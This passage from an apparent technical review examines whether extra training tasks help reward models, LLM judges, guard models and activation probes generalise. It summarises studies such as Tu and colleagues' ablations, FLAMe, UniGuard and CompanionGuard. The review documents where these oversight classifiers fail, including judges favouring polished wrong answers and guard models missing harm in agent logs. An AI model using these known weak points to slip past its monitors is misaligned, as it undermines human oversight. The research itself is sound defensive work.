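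One reason is that PAWS is hard to learn. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each challenge set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS climbed slowly to around 90%. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 for HANS. The number of minority examples a model needs therefore depends on the pattern it has to learn from them, so it is hard to predict how many a reward model would need.

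### Removing the counterexamples

These gains have at least two possible explanations. The challenge sets among the added datasets may have taught the encoder not to rely on word overlap, or the added data may have helped the model learn from the counterexamples already in the target dataset.

Tu and colleagues first left out one added dataset at a time. Leaving out HANS lowered BERT-base's accuracy on PAWS-QQP by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI, an ordinary dataset, lowered it by 3.6. For the paraphrase task, this counts against the first explanation. The evidence from the entailment task is less clear, because leaving out PAWS lowered accuracy on HANS by 3.6 points, while leaving out SNLI, which is nine times as large as PAWS, lowered it by 1.3.

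They then removed 228 minority examples from QQP, about 0.06% of the dataset. These were pairs of sentences that use exactly the same words but are not paraphrases. As a control, they removed 228 random pairs instead. They did the same with 727 minority examples in MNLI, one of the added datasets here.

| Removed from the training data | BERT-base on PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3% |
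| 228 minority pairs from QQP | 38.2% |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0% |
| 727 minority pairs from MNLI | 44.3% |

Removing the 228 minority pairs eliminated 7.7 of the 9.8 points that multitask training had added. Accuracy on QQP's ordinary test data stayed at 91.3%, so an in-distribution test would not have shown the change. The minority pairs in MNLI had little effect. The researchers conclude that multitask learning helps a model generalise from counterexamples in the *target* dataset but does not let it extrapolate to patterns with no such examples.

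The HANS results by category support the same conclusion. HANS has three categories of sentence pair. In one, the second sentence reuses the first one's words in any order, and 85% of the 727 minority examples in MNLI resemble this category. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5% in that category, but only from 59.1% to 61.9% and from 52.7% to 53.1% in the other two.

The ablation is less conclusive about how much multitask training helps. The paper compares the 38.2% with the 36.1% of a model trained on QQP alone, but that model was trained with the 228 minority pairs. Without them it might have scored lower, perhaps close to the 31% that a program would get by always answering "paraphrase". Multitask training would then have added up to seven points, even with no exact counterexamples in the target data. A fair estimate needs a fourth condition that trains the model on QQP alone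 without those pairs. Some near-counterexamples also remained, since the researchers removed only pairs with complete word overlap.

Longer fine-tuning seems to help through the same minority examples, which a model learns last. Earlier studies, which used fewer passes through the data, had reported 53.8% on HANS and 33.5% on PAWS-QQP for BERT-base trained on the target task alone. Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes and got 62.5% and 36.1%. On HANS, this gain is larger than the one from multitask learning, and it needs no extra data. Some of the multitask gain may also have come from additional updates, because the multitask runs used 16 target examples per update instead of 32 to save memory, which doubled the number of updates per pass. The additional updates probably don't explain the multitask result on PAWS-QQP, where much longer training had added only 2.6 points.

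If the conclusion carries over to reward models, the developer with 50 medical pairs in which the longer answer is worse might gain from adding legal and factual data, though she should expect little gain if she had no such pairs. She could also easily repeat the ablation for any shortcut she suspects, by training once without the pairs that contradict it and once without the same number of random pairs.

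### Pretraining as the sequential version

Almost every overseer classifier learns from more than one task. Its language model learns to predict text before the developer fine-tunes it on labelled judgements. This is *transfer learning*, and it resembles the case in which Maurer and colleagues keep the encoder and train a new output layer. But fine-tuning usually changes the encoder as well, and the original task no longer contributes to the loss, so nothing restores a useful feature if the encoder loses it during fine-tuning.

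Tu and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining also depended on minority examples. A BERT-base model with random initial parameters scored 49.9% on HANS, the same as guessing, while the pretrained one scored 62.5%. The researchers then removed MNLI's non-entailment pairs, starting with those with the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4%, most pretrained models also scored near 50%. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect. On PAWS-QQP, for which the training data contains few counterexamples of a harder kind, pretraining didn't help BERT-base, which scored 40.6% without it and 36.1% with it.

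Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, explain why with a simple model. They consider logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, trained on inputs that don't vary in every possible direction. They prove that training from the initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

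The first part depends only on the training data. The second part is whatever the initial weights contained in directions that the training inputs never use, and it is the only part pretraining can change. Suppose the medical answers in training are all ordinary prose. The data then doesn't determine how the model will score an answer that contains computer code, so that score depends on pretraining. But the training answers differ in length, so the data determines the weight on length regardless of the initial weights.

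This theorem doesn't necessarily hold for deep networks, but image classifiers behaved much as it predicts. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave the training images a tint that predicted the label and then broke this link in the test images, pretraining gave almost no advantage beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. When only the test images had a tint, pretraining helped substantially. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with dataset biases.

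This is compatible with Tu and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining doesn't enable extrapolation, because the two groups use the word differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mean handling a new kind of input, such as nighttime photographs when the model was trained on daytime ones. Tu and colleagues mean getting the right label where a learned correlation fails and the training data contains no example of the failure. Neither group found that pretraining overrides a consistent bias in the fine-tuning data.

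A pretrained model may need only a small fine-tuning dataset if that dataset is free of the shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an image model to recognise hair colour on just 64 balanced examples, and it performed better under distribution shift than a model fine-tuned on the full, biased dataset. However, Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, attribute many failures of LLMs on unfamiliar inputs to spurious correlations that the models picked up in pretraining.

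### When another task makes things worse

Training on one task can also lower accuracy on another, which is called *negative transfer*. A common explanation is that the tasks pull the encoder in different directions. Each task's loss has a gradient, which points in the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. *PiKE* (2025) defines a conflict as

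$$\langle \nabla L,\; \nabla L_k \rangle < 0$$

where $L$ is the total loss and $L_k$ the loss on task $k$. In this case, a small step that reduces the total loss makes task $k$ worse. According to *PiKE*, such conflicts are common in image models and small language models but rare in large-scale language model training, where the gradients of different tasks mostly agree or are unrelated.

Even without such a conflict, a shared encoder can do harm by making new shortcuts available. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise both cows and landscapes. The landscape task forces the encoder to represent pastures. If most cows in the training set stand in pastures, the output layer for cows can then use that feature, which a model trained only to recognise cows might have discarded.

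Hu and colleagues tested this on two synthetic datasets where they knew which features were relevant to each task, and they changed the correlation between the tasks' labels after training. Compared with training on one task, joint training slightly raised accuracy on the training data but lowered validation accuracy, from 90.6% to 88.2% on the first dataset and from 87.4% to 84.6% on the second. The share of the model's total feature sensitivity that came from irrelevant features rose from 13% to 25% on the first and from 26% to 33% on the second. They argue that difficulty in optimising several losses can't explain the drop in validation accuracy, because the jointly trained models fitted the training data at least as well as the single-task models.

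A reward model could easily pick up a shortcut from an added task. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model called SMORM with one output layer for preferences and another for ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. To predict verbosity, the encoder has to represent length, and the preference layer can then use it. The ratings still seem to have helped overall, because SMORM chose better responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompts than the reward models it was compared with. But the experiment doesn't show whether the ratings helped SMORM learn from minority examples or worked in some other way.

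The right auxiliary task can make the intended feature *more* attractive than the shortcut. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, used the task of reconstructing an input after adding noise to it. In their synthetic data, the intended feature and the shortcut both average +1 or −1, but the shortcut varies less around those values (a variance of 0.1 against 0.6), so a classifier tends to prefer it. Reconstruction has the opposite preference. With noise of variance 1, the best reconstruction weight is

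$$w = \frac{\sigma^2 + 1}{\sigma^2 + 1 + 1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the feature's own variance. This gives 0.62 for the intended feature and 0.52 for the shortcut. The preference only matters if the encoder is too limited to keep both features at full strength. Kulkarni and colleagues measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut. With a tight limit on the encoder's weights, adding reconstruction raised it from 64% to 94%. With a loose limit, the same auxiliary task lowered it from 48% to 0%.

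Results on real data were more modest. One test used a small sample of online comments labelled for toxicity, much like a guard model's training data, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women can act as the shortcut. Predicting masked words in the comments as a second task raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 58.3%, although each figure varied by about six points between runs. On a dataset of bird photographs, where the background is the shortcut, a similar second task made no difference (80.1% both times). Combining the second task with a penalty that limits the encoder raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets, to 53.7% on comments and 83.3% on birds, but the gain on comments was smaller than without the penalty. These gains depended on pretraining. For models that started from random parameters, the combination left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged on comments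 and lowered it on birds, from 4.5% to 1.7%.

Labels for the shortcut helped more than the second task did. Choosing among ordinary single-task models by their worst-group accuracy on validation data, instead of their average accuracy, raised the result on comments from 51.6% to 67.4%. This required group labels only for the validation set.

Reconstruction may not suit reward models, though. Zhang, Liu and colleagues discuss GRM, an earlier method that trains a reward model to generate text while it learns preferences. They report that the two objectives conflict, which makes training unstable and sensitive to the weight on each loss.

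Training on tasks in sequence can also cause negative transfer. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) uses the term for pretrained knowledge that harms a later task, and notes that many remedies from joint training don't apply because the pretraining data is usually unavailable by then. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) trained a language model on one type of problem at a time, such as mathematics or code. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, raised accuracy on the trained type by 4.0% on average and lowered it on the others by 5.1%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers, raised accuracy by 6.8% on the trained type and 2.3% on the others. These models solved problems instead of judging answers, but most reward models and guard models also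 learn from fixed labels, so the supervised fine-tuning result is probably the closer comparison.

### Does the explanation hold for large language models?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Tu and colleagues' ablation on a large language model, although a more exhaustive search might find one. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, while current overseer classifiers often have billions. RoBERTa's results on HANS suggest that multitask learning can help less when pretraining is stronger, but its results on PAWS suggest that multitask learning still helps on difficult minority examples.

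Several recent experiments cover parts of the question. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found that, on a dataset left out of training, a language model tuned on many harmful-content datasets usually beat the same approach without tuning, but it didn't test which training examples were responsible for the improvement. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) varied the share of training examples that contain a shortcut, for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task, with a method that trains on preference pairs, raising the share from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy from 40.1% to 37.1%. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned six models with shortcuts of controlled strength and reversed each shortcut in the test data. Adding unrelated datasets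 to either of these last two designs, with and without the minority examples, would test Tu and colleagues' explanation directly.

The most direct challenge to Tu and colleagues' claim about extrapolation comes from models that process images as well as text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected many different cases in which such models rely on a misleading visual cue. Accuracy on these images was 31 to 50 percentage points lower than on comparable images without the cue. Fine-tuning on a varied set of these cases improved accuracy even on cues that were not in the training set, so the models had learned something more general than a correction for each cue. Tu and colleagues may have missed an effect like this because the data they added for the paraphrase task included only one challenge set, HANS, which was built around a single shortcut. However, as the share of misleading examples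 in the SpuriVerse training data increased, accuracy on images without a misleading cue fell.

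## Do judges trained on many evaluation tasks handle new ones?

Developers give LLM judges new tasks as well as new material. One developer asks which of two replies is better, another asks for a score from 1 to 5, and a third asks whether a summary is faithful to its source. A general-purpose language model can attempt all of these, but fine-tuning it on one kind of evaluation can destroy its ability to do the others. Several groups have therefore trained a single judge on many kinds of evaluation, hoping it will also handle kinds it has never seen.

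### Judges that learned one format

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four publicly available judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. For the three test sets of answer pairs, the table gives the share of verdicts that match the reference. For Prometheus's test set, it gives the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

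| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 (not fine-tuned as a judge) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus each beat the other fine-tuned judges on their own test sets, but PandaLM lost to Auto-J on PandaLM's test set. GPT-4 did well on every test set, but it also produced the reference verdicts for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's test sets, so its scores on those two partly measure agreement with itself.

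The worst results come from a change of format. Prometheus picked the right answer in only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, it reached 54.2%, so the format caused about half of the gap between it and JudgeLM. Auto-J, which was trained on both pairs and single answers, did better on Prometheus's test than the two judges trained only on pairs. That fits the idea that training on a second task helps, but Auto-J is also nearly twice the size of the other two and was trained on human labels, while they were trained on labels from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

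Fine-tuning seems to have made the judges less responsive to instructions too. On three tests for made-up facts, Auto-J scored slightly lower with a prompt that asked about factual errors than with its usual prompt (58.3% against 59.6% on one of them). But on a safety test, the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. Adding worked examples to the prompt, which often helps language models, lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%.

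Huang and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned judge is really a classifier for one task, even though it writes its verdict in words. To check this, they trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that outputs only a label, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3%, while a judge they trained on the same data to write its verdicts scored 82.4%. On Auto-J's data, DeBERTa did much worse than the judge, scoring 31.7% against 47.6%. They also ran the four judges on LLMBar, part of which pairs a correct answer with a more polished wrong one. On those pairs the judges scored between 17% and 47%, worse than guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. So the judges may do well on their own test sets partly because they favor polished answers.

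### Amount, variety and overlap

Suppose a developer adds 50 evaluation tasks to a judge's training data, and its accuracy rises on a test set left out of training. The gain may come from the *amount* of labelled data, in which case the same number of extra examples from the old tasks would have helped as much. It may come from *variety*, if the differences between the tasks led the judge to rely on features that work for all of them, as the theory of multitask learning suggests. Or it may come from *overlap*, if one of the 50 tasks closely resembles the test, in subject or just in answer format, and the other 49 did nothing.

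She has good reason to care whether overlap or variety explains the result. Overlap helps with tests that resemble something in the training data, but she can't count on it for a task that nobody has thought of yet. If the explanation is variety, she can have some confidence in the judge on such a task.

Two experiments would separate them. She could train the same base model on the same number of examples from fewer tasks, to separate the effect of variety from that of amount. She could also remove the training tasks that most resemble the test and compare the result with removing an equal number of other examples, as Tu and colleagues did with their minority examples. Hardly any papers on broad judges include either experiment in full, but several contain comparisons that come close.

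### FLAMe

In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) turned 5.3 million human judgements from earlier research into 102 training tasks. They put every task into the same text-to-text format, in which the input contains the task definition, instructions and the material to judge, and the target output is the human verdict. They then fine-tuned PaLM-2-24B, a Google language model with 24 billion parameters, on all the tasks together and called the result FLAMe.

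The tasks are less varied than their number suggests. Vu and colleagues count every rated attribute as a task, so one dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity can count as five tasks. More than half of the examples are ordinary comparisons or ratings.

FLAMe's evaluation used 12 benchmarks, 11 of them held out. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, FLAMe scored 86.0% and GPT-4 scored 85.9%. The two models differ in almost everything, so comparing them shows little about the effect of task variety. A better comparison is PaLM-2-24B, the model FLAMe was built from, which scored 62.9% before it was trained on evaluation tasks. But that training changed the amount of data, the variety of tasks and the overlap with the test tasks all at once, and the main results don't include the same model trained on fewer tasks.

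The individual scores give a rough idea of how much overlap contributed:

| Held-out test | Before | After | Related training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, reasoning | 45.2% | 94.7% | Right and wrong maths solutions, working and buggy programs |
| Rating summaries | 13.3% | 48.0% | Comparisons from the same dataset |
| RewardBench, safety | 55.3% | 88.5% | Judgements of harmlessness |
| Whether a document supports a claim | 54.8% | 81.1% | The same question in other datasets |
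| RewardBench, difficult chat | 61.2% | 66.2% | General comparisons of answers |
| Comparing literary translations | 62.5% | 67.2% | Ratings of machine translations |

The four large gains all came on tests closely related to the training data. Part of these gains probably came from learning the format, as with Prometheus, since PaLM-2-24B initially scored below the 50% expected from guessing on reasoning. The translation result suggests that related training data does not guarantee a large gain. On two other tests, which compare poems and evaluate paraphrases, FLAMe did no better than PaLM-2-24B. Differences of four or five points may be noise, because outside RewardBench Vu and colleagues used at most 256 examples per task, which gives a standard error of about three points.

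Training on varied tasks may have helped most on a test of predicting which continuation of a text people prefer, where accuracy rose from 46.0% to 69.9%. But accuracy fell back to 57.5% when Vu and colleagues trained FLAMe for only 50 more steps.

Those 50 steps produced FLAMe-RM, the version with the best RewardBench score, 87.8%. At eight examples per step, they used only 400 examples, all from four datasets that FLAMe had already trained on, so neither the amount nor the variety of data can explain the improvement. The improvement came mostly from the difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 66.2% to 75.7%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 94.7% to 92.2%.

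A third version, FLAMe-Opt-RM, comes closest to testing whether the amount of training data explains the gain. Vu and colleagues took a partly trained model, tuned it briefly on each task alone, and recorded which tasks improved its RewardBench scores. They gave those tasks more weight in a new mixture, then trained the original PaLM-2-24B on it for 5,000 steps, or 40,000 examples, compared with 960,000 for FLAMe. The resulting model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, but that score no longer measures held-out transfer because they used RewardBench to choose the weights. Averaged over the other ten held-out benchmarks, PaLM-2-24B scored 54.5%, FLAMe-Opt-RM 63.3% and FLAMe 65.4%. A twenty-fourth of the examples therefore gave about four-fifths of the gain, so the amount of data can't be the main explanation.

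FLAMe also looks less biased than most judges. CoBBLEr is a benchmark that measures six biases, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, and 0 means no bias on most of its scales. FLAMe averaged 0.13 and GPT-4 averaged 0.31. FLAMe's advantage was largest when the test revealed which model wrote each answer (0.09 against 0.79), and it was also less sensitive to order (0.08 against 0.23). GPT-4 was never swayed by being told that most people prefer one of the answers, but FLAMe scored 0.18 on that test. Vu and colleagues attribute the low bias to the broad collection of human judgements used to train FLAMe, but they report no CoBBLEr score for PaLM-2-24B before that training, so its bias may already have been low.

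### Pretraining on votes

*Preference-model pretraining*, an earlier way to reuse judgements from elsewhere, adds a stage between a language model's ordinary pretraining and its fine-tuning on human comparisons. In this stage the model learns from a large set of easily collected preferences, such as votes on answers in online forums. Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They found that the extra stage made fine-tuning on small datasets more efficient and that the same forum data helped with different fine-tuning datasets, according to *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In Baxter's terms, the model learns the right features from the votes, so it needs the human comparisons only to learn how to weigh them. But Askell and colleagues had just 5,000 human comparisons and tested on data from the same source,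 so their results don't cover unfamiliar inputs.

Wang and colleagues did test unfamiliar inputs, and they used far more data. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, using the ordinary reward-model loss. The two answers in each pair respond to the same question, and the one with more net votes counts as better.

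Before that, they compared sources of votes by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum. The model scored 84.4% on RewardBench when trained on StackExchange, 77.0% on Reddit and 69.0% on Quora. When trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board, it scored 83.3% on RewardBench and 75.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 84.4% and 72.5% for all of StackExchange. Topic variety evidently mattered very little, since the model trained only on votes about mathematics judged chat and safety about as well as the one trained on every subject. The choice of forum mattered much more, perhaps because StackExchange users vote for correct answers more consistently. The experiment didn't test variety in the *kind* of task, because every model learned from pairs.

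The amount of training data did matter for some abilities. Wang and colleagues measured the loss on pairs in which the worse response contains a planted factual error, or is well written but off-topic or incomplete. They call these tests adversarial, but they are probing shifts in the sense used here, because nobody chose the responses using the model's own scores. For models of every size, the loss fell as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the training data cut it by about the same percentage. On questions with a correct answer, such as coding and mathematics, only the larger models clearly improved on most tests. Tests of subjective preference showed no trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the models became less sensitive to style during training, while some of these tests reward a longer or richer style.

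The pretrained models were also better starting points for fine-tuning on sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human comparisons. Gains exceeded 5% on many parts of the benchmarks, and some exceeded 10% when there were few comparisons, as one would expect if the models learned reusable features in pretraining.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used even more data, training eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs. LLM judges under human guidance selected these pairs from a pool of 40 million. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score over seven benchmarks than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model, and the largest model scored highest among open reward models on all seven. These results are good evidence that large, carefully selected datasets help, but they can't show whether training on varied tasks does, because every example is again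 a preference between two responses.

Improving the training pairs can help even without adding more. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, started from 10,000 prompts and had a stronger model correct each rejected response with as few changes as possible. The two responses in a pair then have nearly the same length and style, so those features can't predict which is better. The method also trains the reward model to match the size of the quality difference and to keep generating text. With responses written and labelled by other models, it raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model from 71.8% to 80.2% on RewardBench, and from 19.8% to 34.6% on RM-Bench's Hard split, where style favours the wrong answer. With the dataset's original preference labels as the starting point, RewardBench accuracy still rose by about ten points, but accuracy on the Hard split fell slightly, from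 43.2% to 42.0% or 40.5%, depending on which stronger model was used. A reward model can therefore improve substantially on a held-out benchmark without getting better at cases where style is misleading.

### A newer judge with five kinds of task

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) apply FLAMe's approach to a newer base model. They train judges, called FARE, on 2.5 million examples of five tasks: comparing two responses, finding the faulty step in a solution, checking an answer against a reference solution, checking an answer without one, and scoring a single response. In each round of training, the current judge makes four attempts at every example. The researchers keep one attempt that ends in the right verdict, drop the example if none does, and fine-tune the judge on the attempts they kept. The judge thus learns from its own successful reasoning rather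 than by imitating a different model.

The larger judge, FARE-20B, was trained from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It scored between 0.6 and 6.5 points higher than that model on four of the five benchmarks for comparing responses. On When2Call, which tests judgements about the use of software tools, it gained 15.3 points, from 61.3% to 76.7%. Xu and colleagues had made training data specifically for tool use by inserting errors, such as an argument of the wrong type, into correct function calls. The overlap between this data and When2Call probably explains the larger gain. The 8-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern. It scored 80.3% on When2Call, compared with 64.8% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B, but did slightly worse than Qwen3-8B on two of the other benchmarks.

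These gains are much smaller than most of FLAMe's large ones, perhaps mainly because the base model had less to learn. gpt-oss-20B already scored 89.9% on RM-Bench without any training as a judge. Tu and colleagues similarly found that RoBERTa, with its stronger pretraining, gained nothing on HANS from multitask learning. The comparison with FLAMe is loose because the benchmarks differ. Still, a developer who starts from a recent model should probably expect to gain a few points on general comparisons and more on tasks for which she has made training data.

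### Guard models outside their usual format

Guard models run into a similar problem when a company starts to use agents. Most of them learned to label single prompts and responses, but a request to leak customer data might appear as a user's message, a tool call in the middle of a long log, or one agent's report to another. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, logs of a single agent and logs of several agents. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6 billion parameters) on the rewritten cases and the original prompts and responses, about 8,500 examples in total.

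One part of the training loss pushes the model to represent different versions of a case in the same way. For a version with representation $z$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \ln \frac{e^{\,z \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a} e^{\,z \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

where $P$ contains the other versions of the same case with the same label, $a$ runs over all the examples used for comparison, and $\tau$ is 0.07. The product $z \cdot z_p$ measures how similar two representations are. The loss is low when a version is much closer to other versions of its own case than to anything else. Because $\tau$ is small, raising a similarity by 0.1 multiplies its exponential by about four.

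Pham and colleagues report F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of unsafe cases the model flags, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and $FN$ is the number of misses. The table gives F1 as a percentage on three benchmarks whose formats were not in UniGuard's training data. ATBench contains agent logs, PolicyGuardBench pairs such logs with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs conversations and other interactions with a policy.

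| Guard model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B (the starting point) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG-4B (built for agent logs) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B (built for policy violations) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard's data, ordinary loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

PolicyGuard shows the same pattern as Prometheus, with the best score on its own benchmark and a score near zero on ATBench. UniGuard gained 45 points on average over its starting point. About 32 of these came from training on the new data with an ordinary classification loss, and the other 13 came from the additional loss terms. However, a model can get a high F1 score just by flagging a lot. If half of a test set is unsafe, a program that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.7, so judging UniGuard's scores on the two agent benchmarks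 requires knowing what share of their cases are unsafe.

The improvement came with a small drop on familiar formats, averaging 0.35 F1 points across eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses. An additional loss term discourages the model from being confident about one version of a case when it does poorly on the others. This matters for a guard model that refers uncertain cases to people. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the model would decide at least 80% of development cases itself. On ATBench, the model trained with the extra loss term decided 73% of cases itself, compared with only 34% for the model trained without it.

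They also removed one format at a time from the training data. Leaving out prompts, responses or conversations lowered F1 by less than half a point on every benchmark. Leaving out single-agent logs lowered it by 4.1 points on ATBench and 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench, and leaving out multi-agent logs lowered it by 3.3 and 1.6. So the formats closest to the tests helped most, as overlap would predict. But single-agent logs make up 47% of the training examples, and no control run removed as many examples at random, so the drop may partly come from having less data. No run left out both kinds of log either, which would show how well the model does when trained only on the other formats.

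The clearest case of overlap comes from an experiment that added written policies to UniGuard's main training data, which contains none. The added examples were derived from PolicyGuardBench's own training set. They raised F1 by 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench, but by only 0.4 on DynaBench, which also tests written policies, and by 0.1 on ATBench. The model learned mostly about that benchmark's policies and very little about applying policies in general.

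### A specialist on two outside datasets

CompanionGuard covers a narrower subject, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play such companions in conversations with a simulated user who tried to provoke harmful replies. An LLM judge marked the harmful replies, which fall into 13 categories such as manipulation, infidelity and self-harm. Each harmful conversation usually provided two training examples: the conversation up to the companion's last harmless reply, labelled safe, and the same conversation extended to the first harmful reply, labelled unsafe. Both examples have the same subject and user situation, so the classifier can't use these to tell safe from unsafe. This method reduced the false positive rate to 27.1%, from 45.9% when training on the same number of whole conversations.

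After fine-tuning on 16,846 of these examples, Llama-Guard-3-8B labeled 73.5% of test examples from the same source correctly. The original model, given the same list of categories, labeled 46.7% correctly. *Macro-F1*, which averages F1 over the safe label and the 13 categories, rose from 20.2 to 68.3.

Liao and colleagues then tested both models, without further training, on two datasets of real conversations between people and companion chatbots. On CompanionHarm, accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 73.5%, and macro-F1 from 17.3 to 19.1. F1 for classifying conversations as safe or unsafe rose more, from 27.5 to 42.0. The accuracy and F1 figures imply that CompanionGuard caught 133 of the 420 harmful conversations and raised 81 false alarms on the 971 safe ones, while the original model caught 71 and raised 26. Accuracy hardly changed because the 55 extra false alarms nearly offset the 62 extra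 detections.

The macro-F1 result is more worrying because CompanionHarm uses the same 13 categories. CompanionGuard could distinguish them in its own simulated conversations but mostly not in real ones. It may have learned how the simulated users and companions write, or how the LLM judge assigns categories. More examples from the same process would not correct either problem.

The gains on AICompanionBench were larger, from 30.4 to 59.3 for F1 and from 23.3 to 41.5 for macro-F1. But an F1 of 59.3 on this dataset means that CompanionGuard caught at most 54% of the harmful conversations. A program that flagged every conversation would be useless as a filter, yet it would have an F1 of 87.7, because 1,658 of the 2,123 conversations are harmful. On CompanionHarm, such a program would have an F1 of 46.4, also higher than CompanionGuard's.

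## Do probes of a model's internal activations transfer between datasets?

Fine-tuning a judge or guard model changes the network that reads the text. Training an activation probe leaves the monitored model unchanged and only sets the probe's weight on each number in the activations. Extra training datasets can therefore change which of the model's existing features the probe uses, but they can't add new features to the model. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, extra datasets may have taught the fine-tuned model to represent word order. Researchers disagree about whether choosing among existing features is enough to make a probe work on new datasets, and the two best-known studies of truthfulness seem to reach opposite conclusions.

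### Two ways to train a probe

Suppose a developer wants a probe that tells true statements from false ones. She runs the model on labelled statements and records its activations, often at the last token. Let $h_i$ be the activations for statement $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A *logistic probe* uses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \Big[\, y_i \ln \sigma(\theta^\top h_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top h_i)\big)\Big]$$

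This loss is low when the probe gives true statements high probabilities and false statements low ones. A *mass-mean probe* needs no optimisation. The developer averages the activations over the true statements, does the same for the false ones, and subtracts:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

The same subtraction works on the activations of a reward model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, train both kinds of probe and label a statement true if $\theta^\top h \geq 0$. The boundary between the two labels is a flat surface, or hyperplane, at right angles to $\theta$.

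Mass-mean and logistic probes treat noise differently. Suppose two independent, normally distributed features are both 2 points higher on average for true statements, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 4. A mass-mean probe weights them equally, while a logistic probe with enough data gives the first 16 times the weight, because the best weight is the difference in averages divided by the variance. This makes the logistic probe more accurate on data similar to its training data. But if the first feature is a quirk of how somebody wrote the dataset, the logistic probe relies more heavily on that quirk.

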